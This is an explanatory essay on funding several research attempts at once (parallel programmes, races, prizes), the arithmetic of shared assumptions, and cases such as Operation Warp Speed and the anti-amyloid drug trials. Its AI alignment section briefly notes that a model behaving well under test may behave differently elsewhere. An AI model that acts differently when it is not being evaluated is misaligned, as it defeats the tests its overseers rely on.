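# Parallel approaches, races and prizes in ambitious technical programs, and their use for AI alignment

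## Three ways to put several teams on one problem

A funder of research often has one goal, several candidate methods, and no reliable way to know beforehand which will work. The funder might be an air force that wants a faster fighter, a foundation that wants a vaccine, or a company that wants a new fibre. The natural course of paying only for the most promising method is risky, because early judgements of promise tend to be poor in ambitious technical work. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), the economist Burton Klein looked at 24 American weapon projects begun after the Second World War and found that only three ended up with the engine their planners had first chosen.

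A funder in this position has good reason to want more than one attempt. It can pay several teams to try different methods at the same time, a strategy called parallel approaches. It can leave the problem to independent rivals racing to solve it. Or it can announce an inducement prize, a reward for whoever reaches the goal, and wait for teams to enter. Real programmes often mix these, and the boundaries between them are not sharp.

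In the eighteenth century, the British government offered a prize for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea, which led to the ship's chronometer, as the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) recounts. The theory of parallel approaches began in the 1950s with economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. They objected to specifying an entire weapon system on paper before anyone had started to develop it.

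### Parallel approaches under one sponsor

The standard definition of a parallel strategy comes from *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), by the management scholars Abernathy and Rosenbloom. It is the simultaneous pursuit of "two or more distinct approaches to a single task", where success with any one of them would satisfy the task's requirements (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). Two teams working on rival engine designs for an aircraft fit this definition, because if one fails, the sponsor still has the other. A team designing the wing and a team designing the engine do not, even though they work at the same time, because the aircraft needs both.

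Abernathy and Rosenbloom contrast this with a sequential (or series) strategy, in which the sponsor commits to the approach that looks best and takes up another only if the first disappoints. The parallel strategy costs more at the start, but it gives the sponsor better information for its eventual choice and a hedge against outright failure. It may also have side benefits, since the teams may work harder when they have competitors and the organisation learns about more than one technology.

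Richard Nelson, a RAND economist who developed an early mathematical model of the strategy, argued that parallel work is not duplication when the designs differ. He was answering the usual complaint that the sponsor pays twice for the same thing. If two teams build the same design and it cannot work, both will fail, and the sponsor will learn very little from the second failure. If the second team builds a different design, the sponsor learns something that the first team's result could not show. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that in 1934 the chemical company DuPont synthesised 81 different polyamide compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them on to further experiments. It would be odd to call the other 76 duplicates, or even waste, unless somebody could have picked the five in advance.

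True duplication, in which two teams work on the same design, protects the sponsor if one team does the work badly, but not if the design itself is flawed. Designs that look different may still depend on the same scientific assumption, and the sponsor then has less protection than the same number of independent designs would give.

DuPont's cut from 81 compounds to five is an example of down-selection, which means dropping some of the parallel approaches once early results show which are better. Government buyers use the word slightly more narrowly. NASA's procurement rules, in *1817.7000 Definitions*, define down-selection as choosing contractors for a later phase from among those who worked on the phase before. The same rules describe a "progressive competition", in which NASA awards fewer contracts at each phase until one contractor is left for the last.

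Down-selection makes the strategy affordable. Klein compared development to solving a crime, where the investigator's problem is to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply. In his illustration, a system might cost $100 million to develop in full, but $15 or $20 million would be enough to remove much of the uncertainty about it. On those figures, carrying four designs to completion would cost $400 million, while spending $15 million on each and then finishing only the best would cost $145 million.

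The saving depends on early tests that separate good designs from bad ones. Drawing on about fifty case studies, mostly military, Klein thought that projects rarely had to reach the end before anything could be learned. A preliminary model of a jet engine, which cost $5 to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study did, although serious trouble could still appear after more than $150 million had been spent. He also found large differences between fields. Preliminary results cost a much smaller share of the total for missile guidance systems than for large solid-fuel missile engines.

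### Races between independent rivals

A race is a competition in which separate teams pursue the same result and the first to reach it gains most of the reward, such as a patent, a market or scientific credit. Nobody has to organise a race. Each team finds its own backers, chooses its own method and decides when to give up. A funder who relies on a race may do nothing or back one of the teams.

A race, like a sponsor's parallel programme, raises the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds, but no one decides how many attempts there are. The economist Pankaj Tandon built a simple probability model of competing firms and found that the higher chance of success can justify some duplication of research, but that competition may produce too much of it.

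As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a result is worth $100 million to society, the first team to reach it collects the whole sum, and each team spends $20 million for an independent 50% chance of success. A second team raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 50% to 75%, which is worth $25 million, more than the team costs. A third adds 12.5 points, worth $12.5 million, which is less than it costs. The third team will enter anyway because it considers only its own prospects. With three equal teams, it can expect a third of $87.5 million, or about $29 million, for the $20 million it spends. A fourth can expect about $23 million and also enters, but a fifth stays out. Two teams would have been best for society, but four enter, each partly in the hope of winning what another would have won anyway.

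By the same arithmetic, a race can also draw too few teams. Innovators usually capture only a fraction of the value they create, and *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) bases its general case for public funding on this point. If the winner in the example could collect only $50 million, a second team would expect less than $19 million and would not enter, even though a second team would be worth having. Whether a race draws too many teams or too few therefore depends a good deal on how much of the benefit the winner keeps.

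### Inducement prizes

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The hotelier Raymond Orteig's $25,000 prize led to Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927. The Ansari X-Prize offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Both of these prizes set a fixed goal, but others go to the best performer. In the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, the US defence research agency paid $2 million to the fastest finisher.

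Recognition prizes instead reward completed work that was not done to meet a goal the prize-giver had set. The best-known example in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* is the Nobel Prizes in science. The paper also mentions that sponsors hope such awards will draw young people into science and engineering. They may well do so, but a funder cannot use a recognition prize to commission the solution to a particular problem.

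An inducement prize that pays the first finisher creates a race. The sponsor adds the reward and a public definition of what counts as finishing, which can matter a great deal where no market would otherwise pay for the result.

Economists distinguish between push and pull funding. Push funding pays for research before the work is done, through grants and contracts. The Center for Global Development's *case for more pull financing* describes the funder as betting on particular innovators and giving them money to pursue a specified goal. Pull funding pays for results once they exist, and the funder's promise applies to any solution that meets criteria set beforehand. Prizes and purchase commitments are both forms of pull funding. Parallel approaches usually use push funding.

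A funder can also combine the two. NASA withdrew a contract with Kistler Aerospace to resupply the International Space Station and replaced it with an open competition that paid companies fixed sums as they reached development milestones. This was pull funding in instalments, so companies did not have to finance the whole development before being paid. SpaceX entered the business through that programme.

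### How the three compare

| | Parallel approaches | Race | Inducement prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the teams? | The sponsor | Nobody; teams enter with their own backers | Nobody; teams enter under the contest's rules |
| Who bears the cost of failure? | Mostly the sponsor | The losing teams and their backers | The losing teams and their backers; the sponsor pays for running the contest |
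| When does the money arrive? | Before and during the work | Backers pay during the work; the reward comes to the winner afterwards | After a judge confirms the result |
| Do teams see each other's results? | Yes, if the sponsor requires it | Seldom before publication or sale | Seldom while the contest lasts |

A sponsor who picks the teams has to be able to recognise a good one from its record, its proposal or the opinion of other experts. A prize sponsor does not need this ability, because teams judge their own chances and the weak ones have some reason to stay out. The National Research Council expected prizes to attract individuals, informal groups and firms that would never apply for a research grant, since entrants do not have to prove their ability first.

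It also noted a drawback of the same arrangement, that entrants have to pay for their own research. Clancy and colleagues add that the longer the gap between spending and reward, the more the entrants' borrowing costs mount up, and teams without backers willing to wait drop out. Each remaining team may try harder than it would on a grant, but if the teams that left were among the most likely to succeed, the chance that anyone succeeds can fall.

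At least when one team's finding would speed up another's work, a single sponsor's clearest advantage is that it can make sharing results a condition of the grant. The National Research Council thought prizes, by contrast, would probably inhibit sharing while the contest runs. It presented its whole list of strengths and weaknesses as hypotheses to test, because there was little experience with modern prizes in 2007.

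### Verifiability

All of this assumes that someone can recognise success. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a judge can tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Reaching an altitude of 100 kilometres is highly verifiable, because a tracking record shows whether a craft got there. It is much harder to verify that a treatment will prevent a disease twenty years from now, even if everyone agrees on the aim.

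Before any work begins, the sponsor of a prize must define success in a way that can be verified. Clancy and colleagues suggest that "work to improve pandemic preparedness" may be good enough as the terms of a grant, but a sponsor who pays only for success needs something closer to a universal vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. With vaguer terms, the sponsor could take the result and refuse to pay on the pretext that it fell short, and teams that expect this will put in less effort. The sponsor may also have to pay for an entry that meets the letter of the rules but does not solve the problem.

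Parallel approaches also need a judge when the sponsor chooses which ones to continue, but the sponsor has more freedom in how it decides. It can weigh several kinds of evidence, change its tests as it learns, or keep two approaches going because it cannot yet tell which is better. In a race, customers, patent offices or other scientists do the judging.

### The case of AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how to do it. Some train models on human judgements of their behaviour, and use other AI systems to help people assess work that is too long or difficult to check unaided. Others try to read a model's aims from its internal computations, and others want a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems before they trust any technique. Each of these alignment approaches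 is a research programme with its own account of how developers could achieve alignment. Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because the methods will have to work on systems more capable than any now available for testing, and partly because a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a policymaker can name without being able to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like. The companies, governments and foundations that pay for alignment research therefore have an especially hard choice, and parallel funding, races and prizes would each expose them to a different risk. If they fund rival approaches in parallel, they pay for the failures, and they gain little if all the approaches fail for the same reason. A race between companies would reward speed and give each company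 a motive to keep its findings to itself. A prize might attract people whom no funder has heard of, but its sponsor would have to write a test in advance and then pay for whatever passed it.

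## How much a second approach adds when approaches can fail together

If a funder already has one approach with a 20% chance of working, paying for a second that is just as likely to work raises the chance of at least one success to 36%, provided the two share nothing that could make both fail. The figure is below 40% because sometimes both work, and the funder needs only one success.

The easiest way to calculate this is through failure. An approach with probability p of working fails with probability 1 − p. If the approaches are independent, so that learning how one turned out would not change anyone's estimate for the others, the chances of failure multiply, and all n approaches fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is what remains:

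1 − (1 − p)^n

If each approach independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Each extra approach adds less than the one before, because it matters only when all the others fail. The second adds 16 percentage points, the third about 13 and the fifth about 8. Fourteen approaches would raise the chance above 95%.

That last figure is doubtful, because it implies that anyone could be nearly certain of solving a hard problem by paying for enough long shots. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the approaches are independent, and they hardly ever are. People who work on the same problem usually draw on the same body of science, and often on the same few claims within it.

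### One assumption under several approaches

Suppose that every approach depends on a single claim, for instance that a certain protein causes a disease. The claim is true with probability s. If it is false, all the approaches fail. If it is true, each works with probability q, and they are independent in every other respect. The chance that at least one works is then

s[1 − (1 − q)^n]

The part in brackets is the earlier formula with q in place of p. Multiplying it by s accounts for the cases in which the shared assumption is false and no approach can work. As n grows, the bracket gets closer to 1 and the whole expression gets closer to s, so the chance of success stays below the chance that the assumption is true, however many approaches the funder pays for.

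If s is 0.4 and q is 0.5, each approach still has a 20% chance of success by itself (0.4 × 0.5), so a funder who looked at the proposals one at a time would see no difference from the independent case. But five together have a 39% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 67% if they were independent. Funding ten raises the chance only to 40%, which is less than three independent approaches would give.

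The table keeps every approach at 20% and changes only how much of the risk they share.

| Chance that the shared assumption holds (s) | Chance that each approach works if it holds (q) | One approach | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent) | 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

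In the bottom row, the approaches all succeed or fail together, so funding more than one doesn't raise the chance of success. In the second row, the approaches share an assumption that is probably true. Sharing it barely lowers the chance that at least one of two approaches succeeds, but it starts to matter when a funder backs many.

A funder can recover much of the loss by moving some of the money to approaches that rest on a different assumption. Suppose three of the five approaches rest on one assumption and two on another, and each assumption has an independent 40% chance of holding. The group of three succeeds with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^3), or 35%, and the pair with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^2), or 30%. Both groups fail with probability 0.65 × 0.70, so the funder has about a 55% chance of at least one success. The number of approaches and each one's chance of success are the same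 as before.

A funder can do better than independence if the two assumptions are rival theories, of which at most one can be true. The groups then never succeed together, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances, 65%. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, mention in a footnote that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to proceed and nobody knows which, so the failure of one project makes the others more likely to work.

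The same arithmetic can be used to compare a familiar approach with an unusual one. Four approaches that all rest on the same assumption, which has a 40% chance of holding, give a 37.5% chance of success, and a fifth of the same kind adds only 1.25 percentage points. An approach that does not depend on the assumption would add as much with only a 2% chance of working, because it can succeed when all the others fail. A review panel that scored proposals one at a time would choose the fifth approach of the same kind, with its 20% chance of working, over one that does not need the assumption and has a 10% chance. The overall chance of success would then be five percentage points lower than with the other choice.

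### Why teams choose similar projects

Scherer's simulations treat each project as a dart thrown at a board of possible payoffs. They assume that the throws are independent, but Scherer warned that real ones may not be. Despite the value of diversity, an organisation that launches several trials may favour certain broad technical approaches over others. More of its darts then hit the same spot, and the average payoff for a given number of trials falls.

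Scherer was describing the habits of thought of a single sponsor. There is an argument that separate, competing teams also choose similar approaches, even though each would like to find what the others have missed.

Suppose two teams compete for a result worth $100 million, with a coin toss deciding who was first if both succeed. The best-known method has a 40% chance of working, and if it works, it works for both teams. A second method, whose success is independent of the first, has a 20% chance. If both teams use the best-known method, each can expect $20 million. A team that switched to the second method could expect only $16 million, so neither switches. Yet one team switching would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 40% to 52%, which would be worth $12 million to society. The switching team would lose $4 million in expected winnings, while its rival's would rise from $20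 million to $36 million because the rival would no longer face a coin toss every time it succeeded.

Dasgupta and Maskin generalized the argument. In their model, two research teams each choose a project from a continuous range, and the closer the projects are, the more correlated their results. Unusual projects, towards the ends of the range, cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. The teams choose at the same time, each knowing the other's costs and possible rewards. Under some symmetry conditions, they choose projects more alike than would be best for society. As in the example, this happens because a team that moves away from its rival makes the rival more likely to succeed when the team itself fails, which benefits society but not the team.

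They also worked out a version in which each project either succeeds or fails. All projects cost the same, but unusual ones are less likely to succeed, and the winner may not capture the full social value. The projects in this version were also too alike.

The model isolates the winner-takes-all reward as the cause of crowding by leaving out several other things that can go wrong in a research race. The number of teams is fixed, so the crowding does not come from too many entrants. In the main version, the winner receives the result's full value to society, so underpayment is not the cause either. The argument covers only two teams, however, and has no data behind it. Historians had found many cases in which separate researchers made the same discovery, but Dasgupta and Maskin did not treat these as proof, because even an ideal set of projects would produce some. They called their conclusion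 tentative, although they also ended by telling academics that their projects were "far too similar".

A sponsor that pays for both teams can avoid this trap because it does not care which one wins. It would still have to notice that the teams' methods were alike.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government did set out to buy different kinds of approach. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments announced that May, aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, describes the strategy as a portfolio spread over several platforms, which are methods of provoking an immune response. Several companies can build different products on one platform.

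Operation Warp Speed planned to support two vaccine candidates on each of four platforms, as its leaders Slaoui and Hepburn wrote in a 2020 article excerpted in *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. The platforms correspond to the families in the example above. Using several protects the buyer if one turns out to be unsafe, ineffective, too slow or too hard to manufacture. The programme eventually announced six candidates on three platforms.

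The mRNA vaccines use tiny fat particles to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, and the viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus. The protein vaccines deliver a finished protein with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. GAO counted the protein platform as proven and the other two as new to licensed vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) describes the programme as of 1 March 2021, less than ten months after it began.

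| Candidate | Platform | Reported efficacy | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 95% | Authorised for emergency use |
| Moderna | mRNA | 94.5% | Authorised for emergency use |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | 72% | Authorised for emergency use |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | 70% | In later-stage trials |
| Novavax | Protein | 95.6% | In final-stage trials |
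| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | None yet | In early trials |

The percentages come from separate trials, so small differences between them mean little.

By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing the vaccines. Moderna's total reached $2.48 billion and Novavax had $1.6 billion for large-scale manufacturing, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2023), a reposted encyclopaedia article. AstraZeneca agreed to supply 300 million doses for $1.2 billion. Pfizer/BioNTech had only a purchase contract, with no federal development money, so one of the first two vaccines came through pull funding.

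The spread of platforms does not clearly explain this success, because the first two vaccines to arrive both used mRNA. A buyer who had put everything into mRNA would also have had a vaccine in December 2020. The case for the spread is that hardly anyone could have justified that bet beforehand. The mRNA platform had no licensed product, and a cautious buyer who wanted only one platform might well have picked the two protein vaccines, neither of which had authorisation by March 2021.

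The platforms also shared one large assumption, that an immune response to the virus's spike protein would protect people without harming them. The virus uses this surface protein to enter human cells, and all six candidates were designed to train the immune system to recognise it. If the assumption had been wrong, all six could have failed together, and the $13 billion would have gone to three methods of delivering the wrong target. The assumption turned out to be right, as trials of the first two vaccines found about 95% efficacy and later candidates on the other platforms also worked.

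Some vaccine candidates outside Warp Speed did fail. Merck and its partner IAVI dropped one in January 2021 because it was not effective enough. A federal health agency had supported it. A second candidate can insure against this kind of failure, which is confined to one product.

### The amyloid drug trials

Research on Alzheimer's disease is the less successful case. In people with the disease, high levels of a protein called amyloid beta build up in the brain as plaques. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up drives the disease, so a drug that removes it should slow the decline. The hypothesis guided much of the search for a treatment for decades. Companies developed a series of monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to one target, in this case amyloid. The antibodies differed, but each could slow the disease only if the hypothesis was true.

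In April 2026, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, covered 17 placebo-controlled trials. Their 20,342 participants had mild dementia from Alzheimer's or the milder impairment that can precede it. The drugs' makers paid for all 17 trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), 15 of them tested therapies that failed or that their makers withdrew. Molly Andrews of the UK Dementia Research Institute lists seven antibodies in the analysis. Two of them, lecanemab and donanemab, are approved and in use, so the other five failed or were withdrawn. This count excludes drugs that attack amyloid in other ways.

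The reviewers concluded that after 18 months, the antibodies as a group probably made little or no difference to memory and thinking. HealthDay reports a pooled effect of −0.12 standard deviations on a standard scale of dementia severity, where lower scores are better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient was doing better than about 55% of patients on placebo, compared with 50% if the drugs had no effect. The effects on complicated everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing money, were somewhat larger (0.21 and 0.23 on two scales) but less certain. About 119 in 1,000 treated patients developed brain swelling, compared with 12 in 1,000 on placebo.

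Many Alzheimer's researchers and the companies that sell the two approved drugs objected to the review. Their main complaint was that it averaged results from older drugs that had failed with those from newer drugs that had worked. Epocrates notes that the approved drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, each showed a modest but statistically significant benefit in its own final-stage trial. Eisai, which sells lecanemab, told Manufacturing Chemist that the review had wrongly combined "ineffective antibodies and failed studies" with effective treatments. Critics also argued that 18 months is too short for a disease that progresses slowly, and Eisai pointed to patients it had followed for four years. Alzheimer's Disease International, a federation of patient associations, called the review rigorous in many respects but asked whether pooling the results had obscured the difference between the failed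 antibodies and the approved ones.

This objection seems right for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab, because an average over seven drugs is a poor guide to one of them. But the review is also evidence about whether removing amyloid helps, and the whole series is relevant to that question.

Failures count against a shared assumption, though how heavily depends on how good each test was. After k approaches have failed, the probability that the assumption is true falls from s to

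s(1 − q)^k / [1 − s + s(1 − q)^k]

If s is 0.4 and q is 0.5, four failures lower the probability that the assumption is true to 4%, and a fifth approach has only a 2% chance of working. If q is 0.1, because most of the drugs would have been poor even with the right target, the same four failures lower it only to 30%. Eisai's complaint is in effect that q was low for the older antibodies, and it may be correct. But researchers can make the same argument after every failure, so a field can keep relying on it for a long time.

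The best evidence on the hypothesis comes from the drugs that remove amyloid most completely. According to epocrates, even commentators who defend the newer drugs concede that their clinical effects are small. On the favourable reading, removing amyloid from people who already have symptoms helps a little. The formula cannot represent this result because it treats an assumption as either true or false. In practice, an assumption can be true enough to get a drug approved even though the drug's benefit falls well short of what the funders hoped for.

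Cochrane's reviewers recommended that future research turn to other mechanisms. Their evidence ran to August 2025, and they knew of six unfinished studies that might change the conclusion. When the review appeared, the body that advises England's health service on treatments was reconsidering its recommendation on both approved drugs after their makers had appealed. The trials cannot show what the money would have achieved elsewhere, or why so many companies pursued the same approach. The companies may have done so for the reason Dasgupta and Maskin gave, or the same evidence may have persuaded them all.

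### Estimating shared assumptions before the results

The simplest way for a funder to find shared assumptions before any results arrive is to list the claims that must be true for each approach to work, then mark those that appear more than once. For Warp Speed, such a list would have shown that all six candidates depended on the spike protein and two depended on mRNA being safe. For the Alzheimer's antibodies, it would have shown that every one depended on the amyloid hypothesis.

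Putting probabilities on the list is harder, but economists tried it for vaccines while the trials were still running. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) models four layers of risk to a vaccine. Something about the virus might defeat every vaccine, or a problem might affect a whole platform, a subcategory of that platform, or one candidate. Success required reaching large-scale production quickly as well as passing the trials. A candidate's chance of success is the probability of avoiding problems at each layer, multiplied across all four.

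They took the numbers from experts and the history of vaccine development. In August 2020 they put the chance of no general obstacle at 0.9 and of no trouble in a subcategory at 0.8. They put the chance that a platform would work at 0.8 for those with a long record, in which they included viral vectors, 0.6 for mRNA and 0.4 for DNA. A candidate's own chance ranged from 0.14 before human trials to 0.5 in the final stage. Multiplying these gives a viral-vector vaccine in final trials a 29% chance of success and an mRNA vaccine 22%.

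These figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit of spreading money across platforms. If six candidates were all in final trials, on the viral-vector platform and in the same subcategory, the chance of at least one success would be 57%. With two on each of Warp Speed's three platforms, and each pair in one subcategory, it would be 74%. A funder who wrongly treated those six as independent would have calculated 84%. The real candidates were at different stages, so this is an illustration, not a forecast for the programme.

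Adding more candidates for diversity also had diminishing returns. In the full model, which counts the benefits of faster vaccination, the best plan for the United States included 27 candidates, but the early ones provided most of the benefit. For the world as a whole, spending half of the ideal budget would have brought an expected benefit of $109 per person, compared with $137 for the full budget.

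The first vaccine to succeed used the platform whose chances the economists had marked down, but one success does not refute a 60% estimate, and there was only one pandemic to check it against. In January 2021, Ahuja and colleagues thought that their model had been modestly pessimistic. It had led them to expect several failures, but only one vaccine with substantial investment had definitely failed, a University of Queensland candidate that caused false positives on HIV tests. They added that most of the other candidates would never reach a useful scale during the pandemic and could count as failures too.

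More reassuringly, the plan depended little on the exact probability assigned to the mRNA platform. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the best American portfolio from 27 candidates to 24 and increased the expected benefit to the world from $137 a head to $141. A funder could have been quite wrong about mRNA and still have bought roughly the right portfolio, because it was already spread over several platforms.

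They also tested what happens when candidates share more of their risk, by making problems in a subcategory twice as likely and failures of individual candidates half as likely. The average country in the model then bought 13.6 candidates instead of 8.8, and they concluded that more shared risk calls for more diversification. That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The change was meant to keep each candidate's overall chance of success the same, yet on the figures given, a candidate that had not reached human trials would have become about three times as likely to succeed. Some of the extra buying may therefore reflect better candidates rather than more shared risk.

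These estimates are least reliable when one assumption dominates and there is little history. The experts who know most about the assumption have often built their careers on it, and the few people who reject it may have their own motives. A funder can ask both groups, and can at least write down the estimate before the results come in, so that a run of failures can be compared with it. The estimate will still leave out any assumption that nobody has noticed.

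Even when everyone can see that several approaches share an assumption, it may be hard to judge how much that reduces the value of adding another. Suppose a funder has four approaches that depend on one claim, each with a 20% chance of success, and is choosing between a fifth that also depends on it and an independent approach with a 10% chance. If the claim is 40% likely to be true, the independent approach adds five times as much to the chance that at least one approach succeeds. If the claim is 80% likely to be true, the fifth dependent approach adds more, and the independent one would need a chance of about 14% to match it. The shared assumption behind the amyloid antibodies was well known, but a funder choosing between one more antibody and something else would still have needed to know whether the assumption was closer to 40% or 80% likely to be true.

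## Running approaches side by side or one after another

A funder that wants several attempts at a problem can pay for them one after another, starting the next only if the last one fails. With this series strategy, it never pays for approaches it turns out not to need, but it may wait a long time for the one that works.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In 1961 Richard Nelson used an invented fighter programme, which Scherer later reworked, to compare the costs of running approaches side by side and one after another. An air force has several designs and cannot tell which is best. Building and testing a prototype of each costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Every design can eventually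 be made to fly, so the air force's choice affects only cost and time.

If it builds one prototype and completes whatever it gets, the averages are:

Cost: 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million

Time: 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months

If it builds two at the same time, both are poor with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Otherwise it has at least one good design to complete:

Cost: 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million

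Time: 20 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.36 × 50) = 50.8 months

Two prototypes are therefore both quicker and cheaper than one. The extra prototype costs $10 million, but 24% of the time it provides a good design when the other is poor. In those cases it saves $50 million in completion costs, which averages $12 million across all cases.

A third prototype rescues the programme only 14.4% of the time. It saves $7.2 million on average, less than it costs, but it also brings the average completion date forward by 4.3 months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the air force $1 million. At that rate the third prototype is worth $11.5 million and the fourth only $6.9 million, so three is the best number. If a month were worth more than about $2.2 million, the air force should build a fourth.

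Scherer objected that Nelson had left out an obvious alternative. An air force that finds its only prototype is poor can drop that design and build a prototype of another. Suppose it tries up to three designs and completes the third whatever the tests show. It always builds one prototype, and it builds a second 60% of the time and a third 36% of the time, for an average of 1.96 prototypes. It ends up with a good design 78.4% of the time, the same as if it had built all three at once.

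Cost: (1.96 × 10) + (0.784 × 50) + (0.216 × 100) = $80.4 million

Time: (1.96 × 20) + (0.784 × 20) + (0.216 × 50) = 65.7 months

Running approaches one after another is cheaper but slower than any of the parallel strategies. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted to economists that there was no trade-off between time and money, because the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. Nelson's two prototypes seem to support him, but only when compared with an air force that always sticks with its first choice.

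| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost with delay at $1m a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |
| Two at once, then three more if both are poor | $84.7m | 49.5 months | $134.2m |

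Building three prototypes together costs $10.4 million more than building them one after another and saves about 19 months. This comes to roughly $540,000 for each month saved. An air force willing to pay more than that to finish a month sooner should prefer to build them together.

Neither economist worked through the mixture in the last row, but it follows from Nelson's numbers. It is cheaper and quicker than building only two prototypes, because an air force with two poor designs is better off building three more prototypes than spending 50 months completing a bad aircraft.

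All these figures assume that the designs are independent. If the designs shared a flaw, the extra prototypes would be worth less, whether the air force built them side by side or one after another.

### The cost of delay

Nelson's $1 million a month was simply an assumption, and Scherer thought it hid where the cost of delay comes from. A finished project produces benefits over many years, and a sponsor that finishes late loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime. The sponsor should therefore choose the completion date T that gives the largest value of

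∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H

Here v(t) is the rate at which benefits arrive at time t, r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, and H is the last date the sponsor cares about. C(T) is the cost of finishing by T, which is higher for earlier dates. The sponsor should keep paying to finish sooner until saving one more month would cost as much as a month of benefits is worth. If a new machine would save a company $5 million a month, the company should be willing to pay nearly that much to get it a month earlier.

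The formula assumes that benefits stop at a fixed date. This is reasonable for a weapon that the enemy will eventually surpass, or a vaccine for an epidemic that will end. Other inventions would be useful for the same number of years whenever they arrived, so a delay only postpones their benefits, which is a smaller loss.

On this account, the larger the benefits, the stronger the case for trying approaches in parallel rather than one after another. Scherer noted that small university projects usually try one approach at a time, while important problems tend to have many researchers working on them at once. He did not claim that either practice was optimal.

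### How many trials, and in how many rounds

A sponsor can combine the two strategies by running several approaches in each of several rounds and stopping when one succeeds. In a 1966 paper, Scherer calculated the cheapest way to do this when each project had a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. The best schedule ran 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. Most of the projects are in the later rounds because the sponsor may never have to pay for those rounds. Modest departures from this schedule add little to the cost. If some projects have better odds than others, the sponsor should run those first.

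In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer considered a case closer to the early search for a drug. Each experiment costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings $25,000 a year until year 25, and the discount rate is 6%. He found the most profitable number of experiments for a sponsor that runs them all in one year, and for sponsors that spread them equally over two, three or four years. The first four columns of the table below show his results, and the profits in the last column follow from his assumptions.

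| Rounds | Experiments per round | Chance of success by the last round | Average time | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years | $88,000 |
| Two | 87 | 83% | 1.42 years | $118,000 |
| Three | 74 | 89% | 1.70 years | $131,000 |
| Four | 66 | 93% | 1.92 years | $139,000 |

The second round provides most of the gain, adding $30,000, while the third and fourth together add about $21,000. The sponsor with two rounds is prepared to run up to 174 experiments, far more than the sponsor with one, because there is a good chance it will not need the second 87. A sponsor with two or more rounds still runs dozens of experiments side by side in each.

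These profits assume that a failed experiment doesn't help the next. If it does help, running the experiments one after another becomes more attractive, as Scherer found in 1966. But he also found that parallel projects gain if the teams can help one another as they work, which might even make a very drawn-out series both slower and more expensive.

The best number of experiments here is much larger than the three in Nelson's fighter example. RAND's research had also concluded, according to Lenfle, that the value of extra trials falls quickly after three or four. The difference is partly due to each trial's chance of success. If each trial has probability p of success, the nth adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of at least one success. With a 40% chance each, the fifth trial adds only 13% as much as the first. With a 1% chance each, the hundredth still adds 37% as much, because there is a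 37% chance that the other 99 have all failed.

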